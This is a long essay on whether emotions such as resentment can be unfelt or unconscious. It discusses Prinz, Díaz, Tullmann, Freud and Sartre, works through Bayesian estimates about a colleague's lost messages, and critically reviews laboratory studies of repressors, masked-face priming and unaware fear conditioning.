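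Tullmann (2020), in *The Case for Unfelt Feelings*, discusses Prinz's example of a passenger who is terrified of flying. During take-off, a friend tells a funny story, and for a moment the passenger is amused and unaware of any fear. Then the terror comes back, and the passenger notices having gripped the armrests just as hard the whole time. Tullmann thinks the fear was there throughout, because otherwise the passenger would have relaxed. But hands can stay clenched for a while after a fright is over, so the fear may have stopped. Even if it continued, the passenger may have felt it without noticing, because the story was a distraction. If the passenger had jumped at a bump during the story while other amused passengers ignored it, that would be better evidence that the fear was still active, although not that it was unfelt.

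This account clearly distinguishes resentment from plain belief. Ruth can believe that she deserved the job without any particular change in her body. If she resents Colin, seeing his name on a message slip changes something in her body, perhaps her breathing or the tension in her shoulders, and her brain registers the change. It is harder for Prinz to explain why her state is resentment and not fear. He allows that a single emotion may go with several bodily patterns, so the pattern may not be enough to identify it. He can add that the reaction is resentment if its function is to detect slights and fear if its function is to detect threats. But a colleague's promotion could be both a slight and a threat, and the tension in Ruth's shoulders will not show which one her reaction is detecting.

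How easily the account can be tested depends on whether an emotion requires actual bodily changes. If it does, careful recordings showing that Ruth's body did not react at all to Colin's name would be evidence that she had no emotion about him just then. But some defenders of bodily theories say that the brain can simulate bodily changes that are not taking place. They want to explain why people can still have strong emotions after a spinal injury has cut off much of the feedback from their bodies. The evidence on whether such injuries weaken emotions is mixed. According to Díaz, a 1966 study found that they do, especially when the injury is severe or high, while a 2002 study found no weakening even after complete injuries at the neck. If simulated changes are enough for an emotion, a calm body is no longer evidence that Ruth does not resent Colin.

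### Treating something as mattering

Díaz argues that an emotion need not involve the body or be felt. He starts from Deonna and Teroni's idea that an emotion is an attitude towards something, but drops the requirement that the person feel it. Believing something is regarding it as true, and desiring it is regarding it as a goal. Díaz proposes that having an emotion about something is regarding it as relevant to one's desires and other motivations. That is why the same basketball game delights one side's supporters, upsets the other's, and doesn't move people who don't care about basketball.

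He distinguishes kinds of emotion by what they are about and which motivations they involve. Fear is about what might happen, and sadness is about what is certain. People admire things outside themselves and are proud of things about themselves. Outrage might involve a desire for justice, and disgust a concern for hygiene.

On this account, Ruth resents Colin if she regards his promotion, in the way typical of resentment, as relevant to something she cares about. The promotion has already happened, so she can't be afraid that it will. But she could be sad about it or envious of him, because sadness and envy, like resentment, concern things that are certain. To tell the three apart, we need to know which of her motivations is involved. If she became kinder to Colin on learning that he had won the post fairly, she probably cared about justice, which would suggest resentment. If only a promotion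 of her own made her kinder, envy would be more likely.

Distinguishing an emotion from a plain belief is harder for Díaz. In Sizer's example, Joe is afraid of the spider in the corner. Mary believes that it is dangerous and would rather it weren't there, but she isn't afraid. Mary seems to know that the spider is relevant to her desire not to be bitten, so Díaz needs to explain what Joe has that she lacks, if it isn't a feeling.

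Díaz could answer that believing a thing to be relevant is different from *regarding* it as relevant, just as believing that it would be good to exercise is different from wanting to. The comparison is fair, and the want need not be felt either. But wanting to exercise adds a tendency to do it, and Díaz doesn't say in the same detail what an emotion adds to a belief. Perhaps the addition is that Joe keeps looking back at the spider and can't concentrate on his book, even though he knows watching it is no use.

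Ruth's resentment might differ from a belief in a similar way. If she only believed that the promotion had hurt her career, we would expect her to update her CV or ask her manager how to do better next time. That belief would not explain why she forgets to tell Colin that his dentist rang.

### Feelings that no one is conscious of

In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine loves Mr Knightley for years before she realises it. According to Tullmann, the philosopher Michael Lacewing sees three ways to interpret such cases. Emma may have had no emotion at all, only unconscious beliefs and judgements that influenced her. She may have been conscious of part of the emotion, such as the bodily sensations, but not of the thoughts that went with them. Or she may have had the whole emotion, including the feeling, unconsciously. Tullmann defends the third interpretation.

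The argument starts from the idea that feelings help explain what people do. Emma smiles more and dances more lightly out of joy, but in Tullmann's retelling she is too absorbed in the dance to be aware of it. If feelings help explain behaviour, and Emma behaves this way, it is reasonable to think that the feeling is present too. Tullmann worries that denying this would mean that feelings accompany what we do without influencing it.

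Díaz, by contrast, argues that if people act in the usual way without a conscious feeling, that is a reason to think the behaviour does not depend on feeling. He would rather give up a theory about what feelings do than accept a feeling that is not felt, which he regards as a contradiction. His argument leaves open that conscious feelings may influence what people do on other occasions, even if an emotion can affect behaviour without being felt.

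Whether an unfelt feeling is a contradiction depends on what "feeling" means. Tullmann defines it, roughly, as an active mental state that consists of or causes a bodily change, plays a role in thought or behaviour, and has a basis in the brain. A feeling in this sense can certainly be unconscious, but only because the definition doesn't mention how anything feels. The definition is also far too broad, since it would count a decision to stand up as a feeling, and probably also the brain process that makes people freeze when they see a snake. LeDoux and Brown could accept unconscious "feelings" of this kind without changing their views.

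The philosophers David Rosenthal and Tyler Burge offer more interesting ways to avoid the contradiction. Rosenthal holds that a mental state's sensory quality and its being conscious are separate properties. On this view, an unconscious pain could still have the quality that makes it a pain, much as a red coat is still red in a dark wardrobe. Whether you accept this depends on whether you think a pain's painfulness is like the coat's redness. Block would say it isn't, because he takes what it is like to be in a state to be experience, and an experience that nobody is having makes no sense.

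Burge writes that pains can be "not actually felt by their possessor at a given time", although what it is like to feel a pain is essential to its being a pain. Díaz first finds this contradictory, but then suggests that Burge means that the pain *could* be felt, and compares this with sunburn. A burn is a sunburn because the sun caused it, even though the sun is not part of the burn. Similarly, Ruth's state could be resentment now, while she feels nothing, because of how it *would* feel if she became conscious of it.

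On this reading there is no contradiction, but also less to disagree about. Prinz and Díaz accept that emotions are the kind of thing people can feel. On Burge's idea, we also can't say which emotion a person has without mentioning how it would feel. Díaz denies this because he thinks we can identify the emotion by its content and the motivations involved.

It would also be difficult in practice to find out how an unfelt state would have felt. Suppose the friends show Ruth the tally of lost messages and she feels a surge of anger at Colin. This might be the old resentment becoming conscious, or it might be new anger set off by an embarrassing conversation in which Colin's name keeps coming up. We can't tell which it is from her report of what she feels now.

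Tullmann also questions whether emotions have to be conscious to do anything sophisticated. LeDoux describes a hiker who freezes at the sight of something coiled on the path, then relaxes if it is a vine or steps carefully around it if it is a snake. LeDoux associates this flexible response with conscious feeling. Tullmann replies that it may also begin unconsciously, drawing on Rosenthal's view that mental states often occur before we become conscious of them. This may well be right, but it does not support unconscious *feelings*. The hiker could relax because their brain has identified the vine, whether or not their fear had any unconscious feel.

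### Itches and heart attacks

Sizer asks whether emotions are more like itches or more like heart attacks. An itch is just a feeling. A heart attack usually involves feelings, which lead people to call an ambulance, but the heart attack itself damages the heart, and it can do so even if the patient never notices it. If resentment is like a heart attack, Ruth could resent Colin on an afternoon when she feels nothing.

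Doctors can identify an unnoticed heart attack because they know what else happens in one. To identify unfelt resentment, we have to rely on what we know about people who feel it. They usually believe that someone has wronged them, they are ungenerous towards that person in many ways, and they often soften if the person apologises or turns out to have done nothing wrong. Suppose Ruth learned that Colin had told the managers to promote her instead of him. If she then stopped losing his messages and marking down his drafts, she would have responded to the news as resentful people often do. It would be reasonable to call what had been affecting her resentment, even if LeDoux and Brown preferred another name. If the news made no difference, she might still be resentful, because people do hold grudges that they know to be unfair, but it would become more likely that she had just got into the habit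 of ignoring him.

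## Whether repressed hostility and anxiety are real states

Ruth thinks of herself as a good loser. She congratulated Colin on the day of the announcement and meant it, and she would be ashamed to learn that she had been making his job harder ever since. Her friends may therefore suspect that she resents him and keeps the resentment out of her awareness because it would be painful to know about. If they call this repression, they are claiming both that Ruth is hostile to Colin and that the pain of knowing it prevents her from finding out. The hostility could be real without being repressed, since people overlook many things about themselves that would not hurt them to know.

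### Freud on unconscious feelings

Sigmund Freud made repression famous, but he was more doubtful about unconscious emotions than many of his followers. He discusses them in a few pages of his 1915 essay "The Unconscious", which is included in his collected works, *Gesammelte Werke*.

Freud had no such doubts about unconscious *ideas*. In *A note on the unconscious in psycho-analysis*, Freud (1912) discusses a patient whom a doctor hypnotises and orders to do something at a set time after waking. The patient wakes with no memory of the order, but at the set time the idea of doing it comes to mind and the patient does it. Freud concludes that the order was "active and unconscious at the same time". He calls ideas preconscious if they are out of mind only because they are weak. He reserves "unconscious", in its strict sense, for ideas that stay out of mind however strong they are. Anyone who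 tries to bring one to mind meets what he calls resistance.

Freud treated feelings differently, because he shared the view that they have to be felt. Yet he found that analysts could not avoid talking about unconscious love, hate and rage, or even an "unconscious consciousness of guilt". In his 1915 essay, he tried to work out what they could mean.

Sometimes, he says, they mean a feeling that the person has attached to the wrong idea. Ruth might be furious with the office printer every week because she cannot let herself think about the promotion. An analyst who traced the fury back to Colin would call it unconscious anger at him, although Ruth had felt the anger all along and only the idea behind it was unconscious.

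Freud thinks repression can leave some or all of a feeling in place, turn it into a different feeling (usually anxiety), or prevent it from developing at all. He thinks the real aim is to prevent the feeling, so repression that hides the idea but leaves the feeling is incomplete.

His example of a feeling that turns into anxiety is a child with an animal phobia. The child's mind rejects a loving impulse towards the father, so the child does not feel the love and instead becomes anxious without knowing what about. The anxiety then attaches to an animal. In the end, the child feels afraid of the animal, avoids anywhere that might have one, and behaves as if the father did not matter and the animal were the only thing to fear.

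Freud thinks that a repressed idea survives as a real structure, but a repressed feeling is only "a potential beginning which is prevented from developing", so this love is not a finished emotion hidden in the child's mind. He says that ideas depend on memory traces, which last, whereas feelings are processes of discharge whose final stages we notice as sensations. Strictly speaking, then, there are no unconscious feelings in the way there are unconscious ideas. He adds, rather confusingly, that feelings may still form in the unconscious and then become conscious.

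On this view, an unconscious idea, such as "that job should have been mine", could make Ruth lose messages. She would have no unconscious resentment, only the potential to develop it if the repression lifted. Philosophers who call an unfelt emotion a mere disposition say something similar.

Psychoanalysts still disagree about this. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms maintains that Freud rejected unconscious feelings throughout his career. *Freud's 1926 conjecture is confirmed* disputes this, citing passages in which Freud seems to accept them, including one about sources of affect "which had previously remained unconscious and suppressed". Both sides can quote the 1915 essay, but what Freud believed would not settle whether Ruth is angry. Solms also has his own theory, which *Integrating neuropsychoanalytic and neuropsychiatric perspectives into psychiatric clinical neuroscience curricula*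 (2026) explains. He holds that feeling is conscious by nature, so the id, the instinctual part of the mind that Freud considered unconscious, is conscious.

### Hiding the anger, or hiding that it is anger

Michael (2020), in *Unconscious Emotion and Free-Energy*, tries to allow for unconscious emotion while keeping the intuition that emotions are conscious. He borrows the philosopher Robert Roberts's view that an emotion is a way of seeing something in light of what you care about. To be angry with Colin is to see him as having wronged you in something that matters to you. Roberts holds that to *feel* angry with him, you must also see yourself as seeing him that way.

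Michael suggests that repression can block this extra step. Ruth's chest tightens and Colin strikes her as smug, but she does not recognise this as her own anger at him. She will probably explain it differently, perhaps by deciding that she is angry with her manager or worried about Colin's workload. She may even decide that Colin resents *her*, which psychoanalysts call projection. If she finds no explanation, Michael thinks she may take the sensations for signs of illness, and he believes some people develop physical symptoms this way.

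As evidence, he cites a study of patients whose movement problems had no ordinary neurological explanation, 34.5% of whom had alexithymia. This fits his theory, but an illness that doctors can't explain might also make people worse at telling emotions from symptoms. Alexithymia also affects a person's emotions in general, whereas repression is supposed to affect only those that would be painful to feel.

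Someone who thinks every emotion is felt could accept most of this, because Ruth has conscious sensations throughout. Michael also makes the bolder proposal of counting the whole response of Ruth's body and brain to Colin as the emotion, from its start. A response that never affected her experience would then be an unfelt emotion. But he gets this result by widening the definition, and he concedes that in practice an emotional episode will almost always affect what the person experiences.

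Other defenders of Freud concentrate on partial repression, which neither stops an emotion from developing nor lets the person fully feel it. The emotion is strong enough to cause symptoms, but the person does not feel it for what it is. A standard example is the patient Josef Breuer called Anna O. in *Studies on Hysteria* (1895), which he wrote with Freud. While nursing her sick father, she heard dance music from a neighbouring house, wished she were there, and reproached herself for it. For the rest of her illness, strongly rhythmic music made her cough. On one interpretation, her wish to dance concealed an anger at her father that she could not bear, and even a wish for him to die and set her free.

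This may be true, but the cough is poor evidence for it. Breuer's account already includes a wish and a pang of guilt, both of which Anna O. felt at the time, and either might explain why the music upset her later. To show that she also had hidden anger, we would need something that the anger explains and the guilt does not.

### Working out how likely it is

Nobody can observe Ruth's hostility directly, so the case for it has to be an inference to the best explanation, which means arguing that hostility would explain her behavior better than anything else would. People who argue this way usually point to selective lapses, bodily signs, resistance to the subject and a later admission. Freud traced ordinary slips of the tongue and forgotten names to strong unconscious thoughts.

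The lapses are the easiest of these to put numbers on. Suppose that before the messages went missing, the friends would have given a probability of 0.2 to Ruth's being hostile to Colin. Suppose also that she forgets each of his messages with probability 0.6 if she is hostile and 0.2 if she is merely absent-minded. She forgot three of the four. The probability of exactly that result is:

- if she is hostile, 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 = 0.3456
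- if she is absent-minded, 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0256

The 4 is there because she could have remembered any one of the four messages. The result is 13.5 times as likely if she is hostile as if she is not, and this number is the likelihood ratio. The friends update their opinion by multiplying their original odds by this ratio. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, so their new odds are 0.25 × 13.5 = 3.375, which is a probability of about 0.77.

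So after three slips of paper, the friends have gone from thinking hostility unlikely to thinking it fairly likely. But they assumed that an absent-minded Ruth loses one message in five, and they could check this by counting how many of everyone else's messages she loses. The table keeps the rate for a hostile Ruth at 0.6 and changes only the rate at which she loses other people's messages.

| How often she forgets other people's messages | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she is hostile |
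|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.20 |

If she forgets everyone's messages as often as Colin's, the ratio is 1 and the friends' original estimate doesn't change. The calculation also treats each message as a separate chance to forget. If she forgot all three in one chaotic afternoon, they are more like a single lapse. One lapse and one delivered message give a ratio of only 1.5, and a probability of about 0.27.

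Even a 0.77 probability that Ruth is hostile would not show that her hostility is unconscious, still less that she does not feel it. She may be lying about it, or she may feel it without noticing.

Bodily signs have the opposite weakness, because they can be dramatic without showing which emotion is present. Díaz mentions a novice parachutist who was amazed at how calm he felt before his first jump, until he looked down and saw his knees knocking. He also describes a wartime bombardier who, after an incident on one flight, fainted whenever his plane reached a certain height. He denied being afraid in several psychiatric interviews, but he trembled, turned pale and breathed fast before fainting. Fear could plausibly explain these reactions, but so could a defensive reflex he acquired during the incident.

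Resistance is weaker evidence of repression than Freud thought. He noticed that telling patients what they had repressed did them no good at first, and that they usually just rejected the idea again. His explanation was that hearing about something is different from having lived through it, so the new information does not connect with the repressed memory. This plausibly explains why a correct interpretation might fail, but people also reject interpretations that are wrong.

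A later admission by Ruth would be more convincing if it contained something the friends had not told her. For instance, she might remember looking at a particular slip and thinking, "he can chase it himself". This would be excellent evidence of hostility, but it would suggest a passing conscious thought she had forgotten rather than an unconscious one.

### Sartre's censor

Freud wrote of a censorship between the unconscious and the rest of the mind. Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), argued that this cannot explain how people hide things from themselves. To keep Ruth's hostility out of her consciousness, the censor would have to pick it out from everything else in her mind by recognising it as something she would be ashamed of. Sartre thought that the censor would also have to be aware of doing so. But then part of Ruth knows that she is hostile and hides the fact, and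 we still have to explain how she can do that.

He makes a similar point about resistance. Patients often become evasive just as the analyst is getting close to the repressed wish. The conscious self cannot be responsible for this, because it does not know the wish is there, and neither can the wish itself, because it is supposed to be seeking expression. That leaves the censor, which must understand the analyst's questions well enough to see where they are leading.

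Freud had already answered part of this in 1912, when he rejected the suggestion that unconscious thoughts belong to a second consciousness, split off from the main one. He replied that we have no right to call something conscious if its owner knows nothing about it. He could therefore deny that the censor is conscious, but that does not help much, since the censor would still have to recognise what it was hiding.

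A better reply is that avoiding something does not require knowing what it is. People with a sore tooth soon chew on the other side, often without deciding to, because chewing on the bad side hurts and switching brings relief. Something similar could happen to Ruth. In the first week, seeing Colin's name makes her start comparing herself with him, which hurts, and she turns to a spreadsheet and feels better. After a few weeks, she turns to the spreadsheet as soon as she sees the name, and the message stays on her desk. No part of her has to follow the thought to its end, decide that it is shameful and suppress it, because she has learned to stop before she gets that far.

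Michael gives a technical version of this reply. He relies on a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensations and gives each prediction more or less weight. If recognising anger once led to overwhelming distress, the brain may learn to give less weight to "I am angry" whenever a similar bodily feeling begins, so that the thought never becomes conscious. He says that this involves no inner agent, only a mathematically governed process. He acknowledges that this is a sketch, not a tested model. Because a bodily feeling starts the process, the account better explains how Ruth could fail to recognise her resentment than how she could have none of the feeling.

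*Freud's 1926 conjecture is confirmed* argues from evidence in mice that psychological defence against one's own impulses, such as repression, evolved from the way animals physically defend themselves against danger. The mouse evidence can show that effective avoidance doesn't require self-knowledge, but not that people avoid their resentments in the same way.

Learned avoidance explains some kinds of resistance better than others. It can easily explain why Ruth goes quiet whenever anyone mentions the promotion. It would be a poor explanation if she kept finding new and ingenious reasons to postpone a review of how messages go astray, because that would take some grasp of what the review might reveal. It would then seem more plausible that, as Sartre himself held, we can be aware of something without reflecting on it and can take care not to.

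The reply to Sartre also creates a problem for Ruth's friends. If people can avoid painful reminders by habit, Ruth might lose Colin's messages because they remind her of a disappointment, without feeling any hostility towards him. Suppose the friends had initially given hostility a probability of 0.2, this kind of avoidance 0.2 and absent-mindedness 0.6, and that avoidance, like hostility, would make her forget each message with probability 0.6. After the three lost messages, hostility and avoidance would each have a probability of 0.45. Further lost messages would not help the friends choose between the two, because both make forgetting equally likely.

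The friends would have to look at the content of the messages. Someone avoiding reminders of Colin should forget a complaint about him as easily as an invitation for him. If Ruth forgets the invitations but never a complaint, her forgetting looks more like hostility.

### Suggestion, and denials that count as proof

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that much of the evidence for repression comes from conversations in which the analyst already expects to find it. Freud's main defence against the charge that analysts put ideas into their patients' heads was that patients recover for good only if the interpretations they accept match something real in them, so lasting cures would show that the interpretations were right. In *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), Grünbaum answered that some neurotic patients recover without treatment, and others with therapies that don't use Freud's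 theory. A cure therefore does not show that the analyst was right about the patient's hidden wishes. The patient's agreement does not show this either, because the analyst's hints may have produced it.

This is a serious problem for a late admission. If Ruth's friends spend an evening telling her that she resents Colin, and she tearfully agrees, she may have discovered something or she may have given in. It is much less of a problem for the lost messages, provided the friends counted them before telling her what they suspected. It would be better still if the person counting did not know why. Grünbaum thought that Freud's claims could be tested, but that most of the testing would have to happen outside the consulting room.

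Critics also complain that psychoanalysts treat any answer as confirmation. If the patient admits to hostility, the analyst was right, and if the patient denies it, the analyst calls the denial resistance and counts that as confirmation too. This violates probability theory, because the two possible answers cannot both raise the probability of hostility. If a denial makes hostility more likely, an admission must make it less likely. A denial is evidence for hostility only if hostile people deny it more often than people who are not hostile, and that would be surprising.

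More realistically, perhaps 70% of people in Ruth's position would deny being hostile if they were, and 95% would if they were not. Her denial should then lower her friends' confidence that she is hostile from 0.77 to about 0.71, so they can still suspect her, but slightly less strongly. Getting angry at the question might be weak evidence of hostility, although people also get angry when friends wrongly accuse them of spite.

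Freud tried to answer this complaint in *Constructions in Analysis* (1937). He said that he did not take a patient's "yes" or "no" at face value, and that a "yes" counted for little unless the patient then produced new memories that fitted. That is sensible, but it does not answer Grünbaum's objection, because a patient who has picked up what the analyst hopes to hear may also produce memories that fit.

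### People who say they are calm

Research on repressors identifies them without relying on an analyst. Pauls and Stemmler (2003) explain that early questionnaires did not work well because their scores were so closely related to ordinary anxiety scores that they could not separate repressors from calm people. Weinberger, Schwartz and Davidson addressed this problem in *Low-anxious, high-anxious, and repressive coping styles* (1979) by using two questionnaires, one for anxiety and one for defensiveness. The second, the Marlowe-Crowne scale, asks people whether they agree with flattering statements that are true of few people, such as never having intensely disliked anyone. People who reported little anxiety were classed as repressors if they accepted many of these statements, and as truly low in anxiety if they did not.

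They then gave 40 male college students a phrase-association task, in which some of the phrases were sexual or aggressive, while recording heart rate, electrical changes in the skin and tension in the forehead. The repressors had stronger physical reactions than the truly low-anxious students, took longer to respond and were more likely to avoid the content of the phrases. The three groups averaged only 13 men each, but later work found a similar pattern. *The Discrepant Represser* (1983) reports a study of four groups of 12, chosen from 206 male students in Germany, that also measured facial expressions. Again, the repressors reported little anxiety, but their heart rates and facial expressions suggested more.

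The gap between repressors' heart rates and their reported distress depends on the situation. In *Repressive coping and verbal autonomic response dissociation* (1992), their heart rates rose more than their reported distress in a public condition but not in a private one. Perhaps they were covering up their anxiety in front of an audience, or perhaps only an audience made them anxious enough to have anything to repress. The highly anxious participants showed the opposite pattern, reporting more distress than their heart rates would suggest. If heart rate were the true measure of anxiety, we would have to say that these participants were imagining some of theirs, and few people would want to say that. So we should not assume that repressors have hidden anxiety just because their heart rates rise more than their reported distress.

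A few results concern anger, which is closer to Ruth's case. Pauls and Stemmler found that when people were angry, the more defensive ones had larger rises in diastolic blood pressure and more activity in the muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile. Ruth might likewise smile at Colin while her blood pressure rises, but she could be smiling to manage anger she knows about. Pauls and Stemmler also found that repressors' reactions varied a great deal between situations.

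Repressors may also just be trying to make a good impression. *Repressive coping style and positive self-presentation* (2003) reviews 59 studies, partly to find out how much of the repressive style comes from low anxiety and how much from a wish to look good. Repressors also tend to rate their intelligence and emotional skills highly, which suggests that they view themselves favourably in general rather than having a special problem with anxiety.

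Nazanin Derakshan and Michael Eysenck tested whether repressors believe their own reports of low anxiety. In *Are repressors self-deceivers or other-deceivers?* (1999), they had some participants fill in an anxiety questionnaire believing that a machine could detect lies. Repressors still described themselves as not very anxious. This makes deliberate lying less likely, although the questionnaire covered how anxious they thought they were in general, not how they felt at a given moment.

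Their 2005 research, which Díaz cites, did measure feelings in the moment, and repressors who focused on their feelings reported as much anxiety and as many negative thoughts as other people. This favours the experiential account and counts against repression in Freud's strict sense. He reserved "unconscious" for states that stay out of awareness however strong they are, and anxiety that people notice as soon as an experimenter asks them to look for it would be preconscious at most.

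Researchers could test the other possibility, that the instruction made the repressors anxious, by comparing their heart rates before and after it. If their reported anxiety rose but their heart rates did not, paying attention probably led them to notice anxiety they already had. If both rose, the instruction may well have caused the anxiety.

The equivalent would be to stop Ruth as she picks up one of Colin's messages and ask how it makes her feel. If she paid close attention and noticed some anger, her friends would have been right about the resentment, but it would not have been very deeply repressed.

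## Laboratory evidence for unfelt emotions and unnoticed goals

Psychologists can run controlled comparisons in a laboratory, where they choose what people see, measure what they do next and ask them straight away how they feel. Ruth's friends cannot test her this way, because they cannot give her the same message a hundred times with Colin's name on half the slips.

To show that someone has an emotion without feeling it, an experimenter needs a sign of the emotion that doesn't depend on what the person reports, such as a change in behaviour that the emotion explains better than anything else. The person must also sincerely report not having the feeling, at the right moment and on a scale sensitive enough to detect it. Most of these experiments use subliminal priming, an attempt to influence people with a stimulus shown too briefly for them to see consciously. The experimenter must also show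 that they didn't see the stimulus.

An unfelt emotion could have a visible cause. Ruth, for example, knows about the promotion. Hiding the cause is still useful in an experiment, because people who notice an angry face may guess what the experimenter expects and play along.

### Hidden faces and a fruit drink

*Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005) reports two experiments of this kind, including the drinking study that Díaz relies on. The researchers told 39 undergraduates that they were studying biological rhythms and had them rate their thirst from 0 to 11. The students then saw a series of neutral faces and judged whether each was male or female. Just before each neutral face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds.

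In the first eight trials, the hidden face was also neutral, to give a baseline. In the next eight, the hidden face was happy for some students, neutral for others and angry for the rest. After each set, the students rated how pleasant and how aroused they felt. They also poured themselves as much as they liked of an unfamiliar lemon-lime drink, without knowing that the experimenters would weigh what they poured and drank. Some gave the ratings before the drink and others after.

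Very thirsty students (one standard deviation above the average for thirst) poured an estimated 37 ml after angry faces, 58 ml after neutral faces and 79 ml after happy faces. They drank an estimated 12, 29 and 46 ml. Yet they did not report feeling better after happy faces. Their mood ratings, on a scale from −5 to 5, were lower after happy faces (1.70) than after angry ones (2.34), though this difference could easily have been due to chance.

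To check that the students had not seen the faces, the experimenters flashed expressions again and asked each time which of two faces had appeared. The students were right 51.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In the second experiment, 29 students took a single sip of the drink and rated it. Thirsty students wanted about half a cup more after happy faces, but only one or two sips after angry ones. Students who rated the drink straight after the faces would pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. This time the mood questionnaire listed 20 feelings, including "hostile", "irritable" and "afraid", and the hidden faces did not reliably change any of them.

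The result about price doesn't rule out a brief feeling, though. The faces affected price only among students who rated their mood after tasting and judging the drink, and by then any brief feeling could have faded. Students who rated their mood straight after the faces offered 33 or 34 cents whichever faces had flashed up. The first experiment may have the same problem, because its results for pouring combine students who rated their mood before the drink with students who rated it afterwards.

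The effect on drinking is also less solid than the figures make it look. The hidden faces had no overall effect on how much the 39 students poured or drank. An effect appears only when the analysis takes thirst into account, and the figures of 37, 58 and 79 ml are regression estimates, not averages for three groups of thirsty students. The regression assumed that the step from angry to neutral faces was the same size as the step from neutral to happy ones, so the even 21 ml steps are no evidence that both kinds of face mattered. Winkielman and colleagues did get a similar result when they split the students into a thirstier and a less thirsty half. But when they ran another round with the opposite expressions, the faces had no significant effect. They suggest that the students' reactions may have worn off by then.

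The hidden faces did not affect how delicious the students thought the drink was in either experiment. Winkielman and colleagues think the faces changed how strongly the drink attracted thirsty people without changing how much they liked its taste. A rival explanation is that the faces just put the idea of "good" or "bad" into the students' minds, and the students applied it to the drink. Winkielman and colleagues reply that, in that case, students who rated their mood first should have applied the idea to their mood, and the others should have found the drink more delicious. They add that the effect depended on thirst but not on hunger.

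These are fair points against the rival explanation, but they also make the students' state look less like an emotion. Someone who wants more of a drink but doesn't like it more or feel happier seems to have had a change of appetite. Winkielman and colleagues claim only that the reactions were positive or negative, not that angry faces made anyone angry.

Winkielman and Gogolushko later ran a partial repeat with 50 students, published as *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior* (2018). Happy and angry faces appeared for 10 milliseconds to some students and for a clearly visible 200 milliseconds to others. The students drank more after happy faces, especially if they were thirsty, and again reported no difference in mood. But this time thirst did not change the effect on pouring, and positive and negative words tended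 to have the opposite effect from faces. In a second experiment with 48 students, half saw only pictures and half saw only words. Those who saw pictures drank more after pleasant ones than after unpleasant ones, whether or not they were thirsty. The researchers call any conclusion about unconscious emotion tentative, and say that showing mood had not changed would take much larger samples.

The 2018 experiment found no significant difference between the effects of visible and hidden faces. If this result holds up, experimenters could stop checking whether participants saw the faces and concentrate on measuring their feelings.

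Díaz relies on the size of the effect to answer Whiting's suggestion that the students felt something too faint to report. But small experiments with significant results tend to exaggerate effects, because with so few people only a large difference can reach significance. In 2018, students drank an average of 34 ml of fruit drink after hidden happy faces and 27 ml after hidden angry ones, counting both thirsty and non-thirsty students. A feeling too slight to report might well account for that 7 ml difference.

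The 2005 mood ratings do not rule out such a feeling either. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that ratings like these could have arisen by chance even if happy faces lifted very thirsty students' mood by as much as 0.7 of a point compared with angry faces. A convincing replication would need several hundred thirsty people, a prediction registered in advance and a sensitive rating of how people feel just before they pour.

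### Earlier results and failed repeats

The drinking study built on a 1993 paper by Sheila Murphy and Robert Zajonc. They reported that people rated Chinese characters more favourably after a hidden smiling face and less favourably after a hidden frowning one, but that visible faces had no such effect.

On the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that this evidence is far too weak to justify the reliance placed on it. In Murphy and Zajonc's first study, only 16 people were shown the hidden faces. Their average ratings were 3.46 after smiles, 2.70 after frowns and 3.06 in both control conditions, almost exactly halfway between. Comparing each expression with each control gave four *t*-values from 2.23 to 2.59, and a group that size needs about 2.13 for significance. If the control ratings had been a little higher or lower, at least one comparison would probably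 have failed. In the second study, the control averages were again nearly the same.

This could be luck, but Schimmack suspects selective reporting, partly because the wider literature shows signs of it. About 90% of the published results he examined on this kind of priming were significant, but he estimates that studies with so little statistical power should get significant results only about 13% of the time. His own similar experiments, with pictures such as beautiful beaches and dirty toilets, also did not work. When he tried to hide smiling faces on a computer screen, people could always detect them.

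That last observation raises a doubt about the drinking study. The students averaged 51.6%, so most of them probably could not see the faces well, but each had only 16 tries. Someone who was only guessing would get ten or more right almost a quarter of the time, so the test could not reliably identify a few students who had glimpsed something. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* describes a similar problem in research on learning, where a test that is too small can make people who are aware look unaware.

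Other researchers have used registered replications, in which they commit to a method before collecting any data. Heycke, Haaf and Stahl ran two such replications of a 2006 study in which people read about a man's behaviour while hidden positive or negative words flashed up. The original researchers reported that the hidden words changed people's automatic reactions to the man, while the descriptions changed how people rated him when asked. Many psychologists considered this some of the strongest evidence for two separate ways of forming attitudes. In both replications, the hidden words did not change automatic reactions in the way the original researchers had reported.

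Twelve laboratories ran a much larger replication with 1,478 participants. While participants watched a screen for certain pictures, one Pokémon character repeatedly appeared with pleasant words and images, and another with unpleasant ones. Participants who seemed not to have noticed these pairings still preferred the first character, but only slightly.

Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task*, reanalysed the data and found that the effect depended on who counted as unaware. The original rule excluded participants as aware only if they correctly described both pairings without prompting, which removed 7.6% of them. Under three other rules, which excluded between 27% and 48%, the effect was no longer significant. Kurdi and colleagues conclude that the effect came from people who had noticed part of the pattern.

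Even a clear success here would have shown only a feeling with an unnoticed cause, not an unfelt emotion. The participants could presumably feel that they liked one Pokémon more than the other, even if they did not know why.

### Fear without awareness

Similar problems affect research on fear conditioning. In these experiments, people repeatedly get an electric shock or some other unpleasant stimulus after one picture or sound, but not after another. After a while, their skin conducts electricity better when the first one appears, because they are sweating slightly. Researchers ask whether this can happen when people do not know which picture or sound comes before the shock.

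*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* (Mertens and Engelhard, 2020) covers 41 studies in which researchers tried to hide the connection between a cue and the unpleasant event that followed it. Mertens and Engelhard found methodological problems in 39 of them. They also found signs that journals had published positive results more readily. Researchers who ran better studies were less likely to conclude that people had learned without awareness. Mertens and Engelhard conclude that there is no convincing evidence of this kind of learning.

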